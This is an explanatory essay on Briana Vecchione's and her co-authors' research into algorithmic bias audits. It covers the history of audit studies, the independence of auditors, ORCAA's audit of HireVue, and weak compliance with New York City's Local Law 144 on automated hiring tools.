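# Briana Vecchione on the limits of audit-based AI governance

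## What is an AI audit, and what has Vecchione written about it?

An AI audit is an assessment of a specific AI system by people independent of the team that built it, intended to hold someone accountable for what the system does. An auditor might check whether hiring software passes over women, or whether a face recognition product misidentifies Black people more often than white people. Governments have started to require audits by law. In New York City, Local Law 144 has required employers to publish yearly bias audits of certain hiring and promotion tools since July 2023, and the European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to hire auditors. Briana Vecchione studies whether such audits make institutions accountable, and she and her co-authors give several reasons to doubt that a legal requirement is enough.

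Vecchione is a technical researcher at Data & Society, a nonprofit institute that studies the social effects of data-centric technology. She holds a doctorate in information science from Cornell University, where, according to Facebook Research's 2020 profile of her, Solon Barocas and Karen Levy were her advisers. Her recent research is about people who use chatbots for therapy, emotional support or companionship, though algorithmic auditing remains central to her wider work, according to her Data & Society profile. She has co-written five papers on audits and led only the earliest.

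- Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021), in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, asked what people who audit algorithms can learn from the older audit studies of social scientists.
- Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, asked who audits AI systems and which audits have consequences.
- Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, asked which tools auditors have and which they lack.
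- Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, asked how many employers visibly complied with Local Law 144, and what a missing audit proves.
- Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, asked how the New York regime works in practice, especially for the auditors.

Vecchione also spoke about participation and accountability at Data & Society's 2025 panel *Red Teaming Generative AI Harm*. (Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave.) Data & Society employs her, but its positions are not necessarily hers. Serena Oduro, Ranjit Singh and Jacob Metcalf signed its *Response to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration's Request for Comment* (2023), a submission on AI accountability to a US government agency. They cite Vecchione only as a co-author of *Datasheets for Datasets*, a proposal for documenting the data that AI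 systems learn from.

### What counts as an audit

The definition given at the start follows Birhane and colleagues. An audit must have a named target, which excludes studies of fairness in the abstract and tests of hypothetical models that researchers trained for the purpose. An open-source stand-in for a commercial product can qualify. The auditor must also compare the system with a stated expectation, which can be as loose as a list of ethical principles or as exact as the four-fifths rule. Under this US rule of thumb, a group's selection rate is a sign of possible discrimination if it is below 80% of that of the group with the highest rate. The audit must aim for accountability, meaning that someone faces consequences for how the system behaves and whom it affects; publishing information is not enough. The auditors must be independent of the engineers, but they can work for the same company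 in a separate department.

Data & Society's 2023 comment defines audits more narrowly. In it, an audit tests only whether a system functions as its developer claims, or as a contract or technical standard requires, while an "impact assessment" examines the system's effects on people. On that view, audits "will always be a largely technical exercise". Birhane, Vecchione and their co-authors would count both inquiries as audits, so a criticism of "audits" in one text may not apply to audits as the other text defines them.

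The terms for auditors are even more confusing. A contracted auditor works for the audited firm, either on its staff or as a company it hires. An external auditor, such as a journalist, an academic or a civil society group, has no contract with the firm. Birhane and colleagues call contracted auditors "internal" even when they come from an outside company, and put the Digital Services Act's "independent auditors" in that category. Local Law 144 also requires an "independent" auditor, meaning an expert with no financial stake in the employer or the result, but the employer hires the auditor. *Null Compliance* calls this arrangement a "third-party" audit, while Data & Society's comment uses that term for a study by an independent actor or researcher after a system's release. A reader therefore cannot tell from the phrase "independent third-party audit" who chose or paid the auditor.

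### How audit studies lost their communities

Social scientists ran audits long before anyone audited software, and Vecchione and colleagues think that people who test algorithms should know that history. Their account, as they acknowledge, relies heavily on an earlier history by Cherry and Bendick. In the 1940s and 1950s, American civic organisations worked with researchers to document racial discrimination. No statute yet protected civil rights, so the groups had to rely on persuading people with the information they gathered. Some met with the businesses they had tested to go through the results. In a "community self-survey", residents organised the study and collected the data themselves, with training from researchers. Their participation was a large part of the purpose. According to a 1951 manual, "knowledge self-obtained seems more authentic than second-hand knowledge".

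Once civil rights laws existed, audits helped enforce them. In the 1970s the federal Department of Housing and Urban Development sponsored large tests in which people went in person to look for housing. Community groups and local researchers ran the tests and found discrimination against Black renters and buyers across the country. Their findings influenced federal policy.

The partnerships then faded because they were expensive, universities gave academics little reason to pursue them, and social scientists had come to expect more statistical rigour. Live testers made that rigour harder to achieve, since two people carefully matched for age and appearance still differ in ways that nobody records. By the 2000s many applications had also moved online. Researchers turned to correspondence studies, in which they send out fictitious applications and vary one signal, often the applicant's name.

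Bertrand and Mullainathan ran the best-known example, sending four résumés in response to each of more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements. Résumés with white-sounding names drew about 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names, so the résumés with Black-sounding names drew about a third fewer. Vecchione and colleagues get this slightly wrong, writing that Black applicants were "about 50% less likely" to hear back. The error does not affect their argument about the method, which is that a handful of researchers could now run an enormous test without involving anyone from the community it concerned.

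The shift to statistical audits also limited what people could do with the findings. In a paired test, one employer receives two applications that match in everything except, say, race. If only the white applicant gets a call, the researcher can compare how that employer treated the two, though one pair proves little statistically. In an unpaired test, the researcher sends the Black applicants' résumés to one random set of employers and the white applicants' résumés to another, then compares the callback rates. This can have more statistical power, and employers are less likely to notice it. But each employer sees applicants of only one race, so the study cannot show which employers discriminated, an outcome Cherry and Bendick call "villainy without villains".

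That may be fine for a social scientist who wants to know how much discrimination there is in a labour market, but tenants who want a particular landlord to stop need the landlord's name. Vecchione and colleagues think algorithm audits can support the sort of campaign that the early audits supported, because the auditor usually tests one identifiable system with an identifiable owner.

### What the test leaves out

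An auditor who names the system may still have caught only part of the discrimination. Most hiring studies stop at the callback. Quillian and colleagues analysed over 100 audit studies of racial discrimination in employment and found that only 13 looked at job offers, even though substantial further discrimination happens after the callback. There are decent reasons for stopping early, since paper applications are easy to control and a fake candidate who attends an interview may take a real candidate's slot. But an auditor who tests only the software also misses this later discrimination. A hiring tool can produce a balanced shortlist from which a manager picks the white men. Vecchione and colleagues therefore ask for "end-to-end" audits, which cover both the system and the people who act on its output.

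People may not use software as its maker recommends. When the American Civil Liberties Union tested Amazon's face recognition product on members of Congress, the product wrongly matched 28 of them to mugshots. Amazon objected that the ACLU had set the confidence threshold, the score above which the software reports a match, at 80%, while the company recommended 99% for public safety work. The ACLU replied that 80% was the default. Vecchione and colleagues side with the ACLU, arguing that an audit is most useful when it tests a product under actual rather than ideal conditions of use. The exchange does not show which threshold police departments used. But Vecchione and colleagues also cite research showing that police had fed composite sketches and photographs of celebrity lookalikes into face recognition systems, which suggests that police did not follow the instructions closely.

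Chatbots have made this problem larger. Testing their answers takes few resources, and many groups now do it. But Marsh (2026) points out in *We Need Google Trends for AI* that a prompt that produces harmful answers matters little if no real person would type it. A prompt that produces a harmful answer one time in a hundred could be a serious risk if millions of people type it. An auditor cannot tell these two cases apart without data on what people ask.

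Audits cannot test for discrimination in the many jobs that employers fill through acquaintances without advertising. An audit also captures only one job search or one credit application, whereas the harm builds up over a life. The paper quotes Small and Pager on discrimination's "slow, lifelong buildup of its everyday sting". Vecchione and colleagues conclude that audits necessarily underestimate discrimination. This seems roughly right for society as a whole, but it may not hold for a single employer. A manager who distrusts the software's ranking might undo some of its bias, in which case an audit of the software alone would overstate the harm.

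### Why the result depends on who is in the data

Résumé experiments test for what US law calls disparate treatment, where a decision maker treats two otherwise identical people differently because of race or sex. This design is hard to apply to software because many hiring algorithms take neither race nor sex as an input. Most people who audit algorithms for discrimination instead measure disparate impact, which is a difference in outcomes between groups, even where every variable in the system appears neutral. They measure it by running the system on data about people, with whatever differences between groups that data contains.

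Suppose a tool passes only applicants with five years' experience. If 60% of the men and 60% of the women in the test data have it, the audit finds no disparity. But if the tool is then used on a pool in which 60% of the men and only 42% of the women have it, the unchanged software passes women at 70% of the men's rate, which is below the four-fifths threshold.

An audit that finds no problems means little unless the auditor discloses whose data it used. Auditors often use the developer's training data, which may be very different from data on the people the system will later be used on. Vecchione and colleagues single out the consultancy ORCAA's audit of HireVue's automated job assessments, which reported no bias and gave no details of the dataset. Local Law 144, which took effect after they wrote, addresses part of this problem. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*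 (2024), the law lets an audit leave out certain historical data, such as particular periods, as long as the public can see that choice.

Vecchione and colleagues are also wary of returning to strict experimental control. They cite Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, who argue that race and gender are not isolated attributes that a researcher can change while keeping everything else fixed. Where someone studied and what jobs they have held may partly result from how others treat people of their race. If so, holding those things constant removes some of the discrimination from the measurement.

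### Bringing communities back, and the price of it

The paper proposes involving affected people in audits again. Volunteers can use European data protection law to request their own records from a company and then donate them to researchers. Companies can pay outsiders who report bias, as many already pay for reports of security flaws. Some audits start without an organiser. In 2019 the entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that his Apple Card credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they shared their assets. Others reported the same, and New York's financial regulator investigated and eventually cleared Apple. In another case, users showed one another that Twitter's image previews kept cropping to white faces. Twitter, which had already audited the system internally for bias, promised changes.

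Vecchione and colleagues concede that community audits involve a trade-off. These audits find cases that a firm's own auditors overlook, and they mobilise people in a way that a researcher's report rarely does. But they are less controlled, because nobody draws a proper sample and volunteers with little training collect worse data. The Apple case shows the risk, since many similar anecdotes prompted an investigation that did not support them. A compromise is to use community reports to decide where to look, and then test the suspicion systematically. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) reverses that order. It starts with a systematic sample of everyday activities, looks for disparities in how AI agents handle them, and then examines whether the size of a disparity predicts which cases participants care about.

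The 2021 paper says less about how hard such work is to organise. Data & Society's Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab, which Vecchione later joined, learned this by trying it with government, nonprofit and corporate partners. In *The Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab* (2024), a Data & Society post without individual bylines, the lab reported that almost all of its pilots took far longer than expected. Some of the partners' staff lost their jobs during the pilots, and one product changed dramatically twenty minutes before the first workshop. Some partners told the team that its presence let them slow an assessment down or say no. The team also worried that by taking part it might be "rubber stamping harmful systems".

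## Who should conduct AI audits, and what access do they need?

A contracted auditor can often see a firm's internal data and test a system before launch, but the firm may decide what the auditor examines and who reads the results. An external auditor can investigate any system and publish the findings, but usually lacks the firm's data and may face legal threats. Birhane and colleagues describe this trade-off but argue that neither the type of auditor nor the timing of the audit is the main reason why some audits have consequences and others don't.

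Clients can influence an audit before it begins. In The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021), Cathy O'Neil, who founded the auditing firm ORCAA, said that companies most often turned her down because their lawyers feared she would find a problem they could not fix, and the company would then lose "plausible deniability". Rumman Chowdhury, who founded another auditing company, said she had declined audits when companies demanded to review them before release. An auditor who needs the income may find it harder to refuse such a demand.

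### Which audits had consequences

Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic audit studies published between 2018 and 2022, mostly at computing conferences. They then chose examples of audits from journalism, civil society, government, law firms and consultancies, and looked for evidence of what the audits had led to. Their broad definition of impact included fines, changes to an algorithm and media coverage of an overlooked harm.

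Journalists had the most success. Birhane and colleagues credit investigations by ProPublica and The Markup with inspiring regulatory action, including a settlement in which the US Department of Justice required Facebook to stop using a targeting tool for housing advertisements. Civil society groups also succeeded, often in court. The American Civil Liberties Union won an injunction against welfare cuts that Idaho had calculated by algorithm for people with developmental disabilities. Among government auditors, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office fined TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data.

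The effects of academic audits were often unclear. Most academics stopped once they had measured the problem, though there are important exceptions. *Gender Shades*, for example, examined race and gender bias in commercial face analysis products and led companies to improve them. Among academic audits of products, models and algorithms, about a third of abstracts mentioned bias and only 14% mentioned accountability. The effects of the consultancies' work were also mostly unclear.

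According to Birhane and colleagues, an audit's goal, target, design, scope and communication can matter much more than who conducts it or when. An auditor who names a company and asks for a particular change is harder to ignore than one who reports a general concern. Working with the people the system harms also helps, as does continuing to campaign after the results are out.

The best support for this view is that journalists' and academics' audits had very different results, even though neither group usually has a contract with the company it investigates. The law firms are weaker support. Foxglove, a non-profit that works with groups such as content moderators and gig workers, helped to overturn the algorithm that graded British school-leavers in 2020. Luminos.Law works for companies and markets much of its work as "privileged and confidential", and its effects are hard to identify. Birhane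 and colleagues attribute the contrast to whose interests each firm serves, but that is close to the distinction between external and contracted auditors.

The comparison is also uneven, because the academic sample includes hundreds of ordinary papers while the journalism sample consists of two outlets chosen for their prominence. Selecting only well-known work makes journalism look more effective. Counting media coverage as impact also favours people who publish for a living, whereas a contracted auditor who quietly persuades a company to fix something may leave no public trace. The survey therefore gives good reasons to doubt that the type of auditor determines whether an audit succeeds, but it cannot show how often each type does.

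### The HireVue audit

ORCAA's audit of HireVue shows how much a client can control and how hard it is for outsiders to establish who decided what. HireVue sells software that records job interviews and scores the candidates. In 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a nonprofit, complained to the US Federal Trade Commission that the company's use of AI was unfair and deceptive. HireVue later commissioned ORCAA to audit its software and released the results in January 2021.

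In its press release, HireVue (2021) quoted the audit report's conclusion that its assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". But in the report itself, ORCAA (2021) wrote that this was "not a comprehensive audit of HireVue's use of algorithms" and that its findings applied to one use case. In that use case, the software combined recorded answers with psychometric games to score candidates on eight competencies. The highest-ranked candidates went on to an in-person interview, the lowest-ranked were rejected, and a human reviewer looked at the rest.

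Accounts differ on who chose this narrow scope. Birhane and colleagues write that HireVue chose it, as do Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) in *Outsider Oversight*, a review of what AI auditing could learn from other industries. But HireVue's chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, told The Markup that ORCAA had asked to focus on a single use case, though the two firms picked it together, and that HireVue was open to any type of audit. O'Neil said she could not comment.

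ORCAA interviewed HireVue's staff and customers, job candidates and experts on fairness, but did not examine the software's code or training data. Zuloaga said that HireVue had not limited the auditors' access at all. If she is right, guaranteed access would have made no difference, because the auditors chose a method that did not need the code or data.

The audit did find some problems. Kahn (2021), in *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit*, reported that minority candidates were more likely to give very short answers, which the software had difficulty scoring, so it flagged a disproportionate number of them for human review. ORCAA also recommended that HireVue investigate how the system treated different accents. Kahn thought other businesses should follow HireVue's example. An outsider would have had trouble discovering the problem with short answers, which is a point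 in favour of contracted audits.

HireVue also controlled access to the report. In *ORCAA's audit of HireVue is live*, Appel (2021) sent readers of ORCAA's website to HireVue to download it. HireVue described the report as publicly available, but according to VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*, readers had to sign a legal agreement to see the eight-page document. By April 2022, the full report could be downloaded from HireVue's website, according to HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022).

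The audit does not deserve credit for HireVue's most visible reform, ending its analysis of candidates' faces. VentureBeat noted that, according to the report, HireVue had already decided to phase this out. Kahn attributed the decision partly to public criticism. HireVue also gave up little, since Zuloaga said that nonverbal data usually contributed only about 0.25% of a model's predictive power.

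Auditors paid by the company they audit attract suspicion even when they have better access and disclose more. Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, describe an audit of pymetrics, another company that screens job candidates. The academics pymetrics hired examined its code, tested it on deliberately biased data and published their full methods and results. Many researchers still signed an open letter criticising pymetrics for marketing the study as a "third-party audit", because the company had funded it and several pymetrics employees were co-authors.

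### Working for the client in New York

Local Law 144 requires the employers it covers to hire their own "independent" auditors. The auditor must have no financial stake in the employer, but because the law requires a new audit every year, the auditor can still hope to be hired again.

Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 practitioners and experts between July 2023 and January 2024 to find out how this worked in practice. They sent 42 invitations, and some auditors with published audits declined to take part. The interviews are therefore better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

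The interviewees did four jobs, and some did more than one. Some prepared clients for an audit, for instance by organising their data. Others calculated the impact ratios and wrote the report. A third group also advised clients on how to reduce any disparities, and a few certified that an audit had followed proper procedures.

Interviewees disagreed about whether an auditor should give advice. Two thought an auditor should only assess the system, and refused to call themselves auditors because they also helped clients improve. They said this work paid better than audits. An interviewee from a law firm saw no conflict between the two roles. Others pointed to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 US law that bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit.

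Some employers conducted early audits in-house, arguing that a separate department counted as independent. Birhane and colleagues would accept a separate department as an auditor, but an employer's own staff would seem to have a financial stake in the employer.

A contract did not guarantee auditors access either. The law places its duties on the employer, but the data often belongs to the vendor that sells the tool. Vendors worried about revealing trade secrets, and their non-disclosure agreements with employers kept some auditors from getting the data they needed. One auditor said they had to be "kind of aggressive with the vendor". An auditor can therefore depend on the employer for income and still lack the vendor's data, which is a worse problem than the usual trade-off between independence and access.

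Some of the data did not exist because certain clients had never recorded applicants' race or gender, believing that this made bias impossible. The city's rules forbid auditors from inferring these characteristics, but interviewees said that the practice continued, often using applicants' names. One client with no gender data assumed that half its applicants were women because about half of Americans are. This assumption cannot produce a meaningful impact ratio because, even if it were correct, the auditor would still not know how many of the women the tool had selected.

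An auditor can also make a tool look fairer by choosing which applicants to include. Suppose a tool's impact ratio for women is 0.95 for office jobs and 0.6 for warehouse jobs. An auditor who samples only the office applicants can report an excellent result without falsifying any data. One interviewee said that the city gave almost no guidance on sampling and that an auditor acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". The interviewee said they would never do this, but the public can't check because only the auditor and the companies see the underlying data.

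### What external auditors are missing

External auditors have even less to work with. In *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale and colleagues catalogued 390 AI audit tools and interviewed 35 practitioners at 24 organisations. They counted checklists and statements of principles as tools, as well as software.

| What the tool helps auditors do | Number of tools |
|---|---|
| Set and manage standards | 184 |
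| Measure and explain a system's performance | 116 |
| Discover harms | 43 |
| Collect data independently | 42 |
| Use access that the system's operator provides | 12 |
| Campaign for change | 13 |
| Communicate results | 2 |

(These counts come from the paper's text; its own table gives slightly higher numbers for most categories.)

The numbers do not measure need, since one good tool for publishing results might be enough for everyone. But the interviews also suggest that auditors had plenty of ways to test a system and few ways to find out which systems to test or to make anyone act on the results. Ojewale and colleagues found no tools designed for cleaning and managing audit data, even though one government auditor said that working out what the tables and columns meant was 90% of the job. They also found no registry where auditors could publish their reports.

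Companies can withdraw the access they offer. Practitioners complained that Reddit and Twitter had begun charging for data researchers relied on. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers studying its advertising with data donated by users. It suggested that a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission had required this, but backtracked after the commission called the claim inaccurate. Several auditors feared prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US anti-hacking law, if they collected data in ways a website's terms forbid. One said that companies usually let in only people "willing to say nice things" about the technology.

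A journalist in the study doubted that inside access was worth pursuing and called it potentially "a trap". Companies can limit what a visitor sees, while outsiders can often collect a system's outputs, which are what affect people. This argument is persuasive for search engines and social networks, which anyone can use, but less so for hiring software. An outsider can submit fictitious applications but needs the employer's records to calculate the impact ratio for its real applicants. The access an auditor needs therefore depends on the question, and some questions require confidential data.

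### Can an auditor work closely with a client and stay independent?

Several of the New York auditors thought stricter independence would make audits worse. One told Groves and colleagues that they had to work closely with clients on data governance "to be able to do a better audit for them". This is plausible, since many clients had unusable data. It also fits some of the research Raji and colleagues reviewed, in which auditors who spent longer with a firm gained expertise about it.

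The same review contains strong evidence that close ties between auditors and the firms they audit make audits less reliable. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that auditors were more lenient towards factories they had inspected before. Car emissions testing stations that had other services to sell to owners were more likely to pass vehicles that should have failed. In a two-year randomised trial, environmental auditors reported more accurately when they were paid from a common pool than when the audited firm paid them. Studies of mandatory rotation between auditors, however, had mixed results. None of these studies involved AI, but the incentives are similar enough that AI auditors should have to explain why they would behave differently.

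One solution is to give the two jobs to different firms. A consultant can spend months preparing a client's data, and then an auditor who sells the client no other services can calculate the results. Groves and colleagues consider both roles essential and want future laws to distinguish them clearly.

Raji and colleagues also propose that companies should not choose their own auditors. A regulator or accreditation body could pick the auditor, or a central fund could pay. An oversight board would set standards and discipline auditors who broke them, and could forbid them to sell other services to the companies they audit. The model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US created after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal. Groves and colleagues suggest a similar board, along with an ombudsman to handle complaints. They also want official standards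 of practice, which could address the problem of hand-picked samples.

The case for accreditation is weaker than the case for independent payment. Raji and colleagues say the literature "strongly supports" it, but most of the studies they cite are about training and clearer standards. They do show that accreditation is common wherever companies choose and pay their own auditors. This shows that regulators find accreditation useful, but it is little evidence that accreditation improves audits. Costanza-Chock and colleagues are more cautious, recommending formal evaluation of auditors and "potentially" accreditation.

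Raji and colleagues point out that every established audit system they surveyed, from nursing homes to financial accounts, lets auditors see confidential information. They do not accept trade secrecy as a reason to exempt AI. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology already tests face recognition systems through an interface that lets companies keep their models private. In Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021), Raji, who co-wrote two papers with Vecchione, suggested that the Federal Trade Commission could share its powers of access with qualified outside auditors.

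Auditors would also need legal protection. Raji and colleagues suggest that professional standards could set the limits of an auditor's liability. They also suggest that auditors who misused confidential data, for example by selling it to a competitor, could lose their credentials. They want certification to be open to journalists, law firms and public interest groups as well as academics.

This could still leave out some of the people whose audits have had the most visible effects. The journalist who distrusted inside access told Ojewale and colleagues that an exemption from the anti-hacking law would be more useful than the access that the EU's Digital Services Act promises, because platforms had always found ways to make such access useless. A newspaper may also be unwilling to tell a regulator or the company what it plans to investigate. So it seems sensible to require accreditation only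 for confidential records, and to protect anyone, accredited or not, who collects a system's public outputs responsibly and in the public interest.

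## How could firms opt out of New York City's audit law?

Local Law 144 largely lets employers decide whether their software needs an audit, and the public has no way to check their decisions. This is the central criticism of the law in *Null Compliance*, by Wright, Vecchione and their colleagues. Better auditors make no difference when an employer decides that its software doesn't need an audit.

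### What the law requires

The city passed the law in late 2021, but its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it only after two rounds of rule-making and two postponements. The law covers jobs located at least part-time in the city and fully remote jobs associated with an office there, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins' summary, *New York City Releases New Guidance*. An employer that uses an automated employment decision tool (AEDT) must post a summary of its latest yearly audit on its website. It must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will use the tool and what the tool assesses. It must give this notice at least 10 business days before using the tool, according to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*.

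The auditor's main job is to calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If a tool advances 30% of the women who apply and 50% of the men, the women's impact ratio is 30 divided by 50, or 0.6, well below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. A low ratio is a reason to investigate but does not prove illegal discrimination, since the employer may be able to show that its criteria are relevant to the job. An employer with a ratio above 0.8 can still lose in court.

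Many tools give scores and leave the employer to choose a cut-off. For these tools, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, which can hide a large disparity among the highest scorers. If 52 of 100 men and 48 of 100 women score above the median, the women's rate is 0.92 times the men's, which is close to parity. But if the employer interviews only the ten highest scorers, and eight of them are men, the women's interview rate is 0.25 times the men's.

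The law sets no minimum ratio. DCWP's *AEDT FAQ* confirms that employers need not take "any specific actions based on the results of a bias audit". Under this law, an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool, though other discrimination laws still apply.

An employer that skips the audit, the posting or the notice can be fined up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use counts as a separate violation. *Null Compliance* puts the maximum at $547,500 a year, assuming one violation a day at the top rate. DCWP has relied mainly on complaints to find violations, so someone usually has to suspect that an employer uses a covered tool and report it.

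### How the same software can be in scope at one firm and out of scope at another

The law covers software that "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. Under DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023), a tool that produces a score, ranking or similar output meets this test only if the employer does one of three things:

- relies on the output alone;
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion;
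- uses the output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, such as a recruiter's judgement.

A bank and a retailer, for example, could license the same software, which scores résumés from 1 to 10. If the bank interviews the 50 applicants with the highest scores, it needs an audit because it relies on the score alone. If the retailer gives the score and a recruiter's rating equal weight, it can conclude that it needs no audit because the score doesn't count for more than the rating.

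But if the retailer's recruiters rate almost everyone 7 or 8, the software's more varied scores will decide most of the ranking. An applicant could lose out at either firm because the software scored them unfairly, but only the bank has to check for this. DCWP might argue that the software overrules the recruiter when its low score sinks a well-rated applicant, but it would first have to learn about the retailer's formula.

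Job seekers have less power to opt out than firms do. The notice required by the law must tell candidates how to request an alternative selection process or an accommodation, but the employer can refuse unless another law, such as one on disability, requires an alternative. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) overstates this provision by describing it as a right to opt out. Some candidates can avoid the software only by not applying. Those who get a human reviewer cannot tell whether that person is any fairer, because employers don't have to publish bias figures for human reviewers. If the employer has exempted itself, candidates may never learn that it used the software.

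### What 155 students found

The researchers tested how much of this a job seeker could see. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, 155 Cornell students searched for audit reports and notices from 391 employers. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, looking at its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles, but did not apply for any jobs. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

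They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). Only 11 employers had posted both. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit, which is also about 5%. Students who failed to find an audit report clicked through an average of 19 pages. Some of the documents they did find were baffling. One employer, for example, posted a bias audit with a long disclaimer saying that its tool was not an AEDT.

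Of the 26 employers that completed the follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Some may have had no hiring software, and others may have had software they considered exempt. One company had stopped using such tools for its New York jobs to comply, which is legal.

*Null Compliance* is named for this uncertainty. The term describes cases where outsiders cannot call a missing audit a violation because they cannot tell whether the law applies. The researchers list seven possible reasons why they might find nothing on an employer's website. The second column below applies the law's text to each reason and is not part of their analysis.

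| Possible explanation | Has the employer broken the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no AEDT. | No |
| It uses an AEDT but does not know about the law. | Yes |
| It has decided that its software falls outside the law. | Only if it is wrong |
| It accepts that the law applies but is still looking or waiting for an auditor. | Yes, if it already uses the tool |
| It has an audit but keeps it private to reduce legal risk. | Yes, if it uses the tool |
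| It has an audit and sends its notices by email or post. | No, but this explains only a missing notice |
| It has posted the documents somewhere hard to find. | Possibly, since the audit summary must be conspicuous |

The 5% is therefore not a compliance rate, and it could be too high or too low even as a measure of what employers post. The researchers drew most of their sample from employers that had hired Cornell graduates, who tend to take professional jobs. Warehouses and restaurant chains might use more or less screening software. The researchers also included employers they already knew had posted audits, which probably raised the figure. The count of notices is probably too low, because the students could not see notices that employers sent after someone applied.

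The largest unknown is how many of the 391 employers used a covered tool. Surveys suggest that AI is common in recruitment, but much of it is used to schedule interviews or do other work that the law doesn't cover. Eighteen audits would be a respectable result if only 30 of the employers used a covered tool, but a poor one if 300 did. Because the study can't distinguish between these cases, it doesn't prove mass evasion, but the uncertainty supports the researchers' narrower point about what the public can know.

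### Why hiding a bad audit can be cheaper than publishing it

An employer with a poor audit result has a reason to keep it private, because rejected applicants or the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) could use a published ratio of 0.6 as evidence in a discrimination case. Suppose, using invented figures, that withholding the audit carries a 2% chance of a $200,000 fine, while publishing it raises the chance of a $2 million discrimination settlement by five percentage points. The expected cost is $4,000 for withholding and $100,000 for publishing. A lawyer who thought the real figures were similar might well advise a client not to publish. It might be even safer never to commission the audit, so that no bad result exists.

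*Null Compliance* argues that discrimination cases can cost much more than the city's fines. It cites iTutorGroup, whose software automatically rejected older applicants and which settled with the EEOC for $365,000. This is weak support, because the settlement was smaller than the theoretical maximum fine under Local Law 144. The argument depends more on the low chance that the city will fine anyone.

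The threat of federal enforcement may also have weakened since then. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, reports that federal officials argued in a June 2026 memo that enforcement against disparate impact contradicts Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination. If agencies follow that view, employers have less to fear from the EEOC when they publish a low ratio, though private lawsuits remain a risk.

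The published results were good enough to suggest that some employers had hidden bad ones. The 18 employers' reports included duplicates from shared vendors, which left 13 unique reports with 386 impact ratios. Only nine of those ratios, or 2.3%, were below 0.8. Yet some auditors told Groves and colleagues that many tools on the market fall below that threshold, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had also taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 in two demographic categories before the students began their search.

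This makes it reasonable to suspect selective publication, but the researchers say their data cannot prove it. Vendors may have adjusted their tools to stay above 0.8, or the auditors may have measured badly. The employer that removed its audit may have stopped using the software in New York.

### What the published audits leave out

The results look less uniformly good in a larger collection of audits. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues searched for more than a year and found 44 reports published between July 2023 and early November 2024. The reports contained 116 audits, each covering one tool and one type of job. In 53% of these audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8.

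That is consistent with the earlier 2.3%, which is a share of ratios, not audits. The 13 reports in the Cornell study had about 30 ratios each. If every ratio had an independent 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, about half of the reports would contain at least one low ratio. Real ratios are not independent, but the calculation shows how both figures could be true. Many employers and vendors evidently did post audits with at least one unflattering number, which counts against the strongest version of the suspicion about selective publication.

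Even a favorable ratio may mean little, because 83% of the audits were missing some applicants' race or sex. Suppose a tool selects 50% of men and 45 of the 100 applicants recorded as women, for a ratio of 0.9, and rejects another 20 applicants who did not give their sex. If all 20 were women, the tool selected 45 of 120 women, and the ratio falls to 0.75.

Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for each group in the audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data. They found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. This is an extreme case, because it is very unlikely that all the missing applicants belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same demographic mix as the rest, the figure was 28%.

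The law also permits some omissions. An auditor can leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and *Null Compliance* found that reports omitted 20% of impact ratios for this reason, mostly those of Indigenous groups. Employers can pool their data with that of other users of the same tool, so an employer's audit may contain little or nothing about its own applicants. Where real data is scarce, auditors can use test data, and at least one audit used randomly generated applicant scores, which cannot show how the tool treats people.

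Null compliance also affects later years. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 follow-ups for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. The other employers may have skipped the required annual audit, stopped using the tool, decided it was exempt, or posted the new report somewhere the researchers did not look.

### Would a tougher regulator solve the problem?

DCWP was a reluctant enforcer at first. In June 2025 its then commissioner, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told the city council that the agency was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and had received no new resources for the job. She promised an "education-first approach" and said that DCWP had not received many complaints (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). There may have been few complaints because employers were obeying the law, or because applicants did not know which software had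 rejected them.

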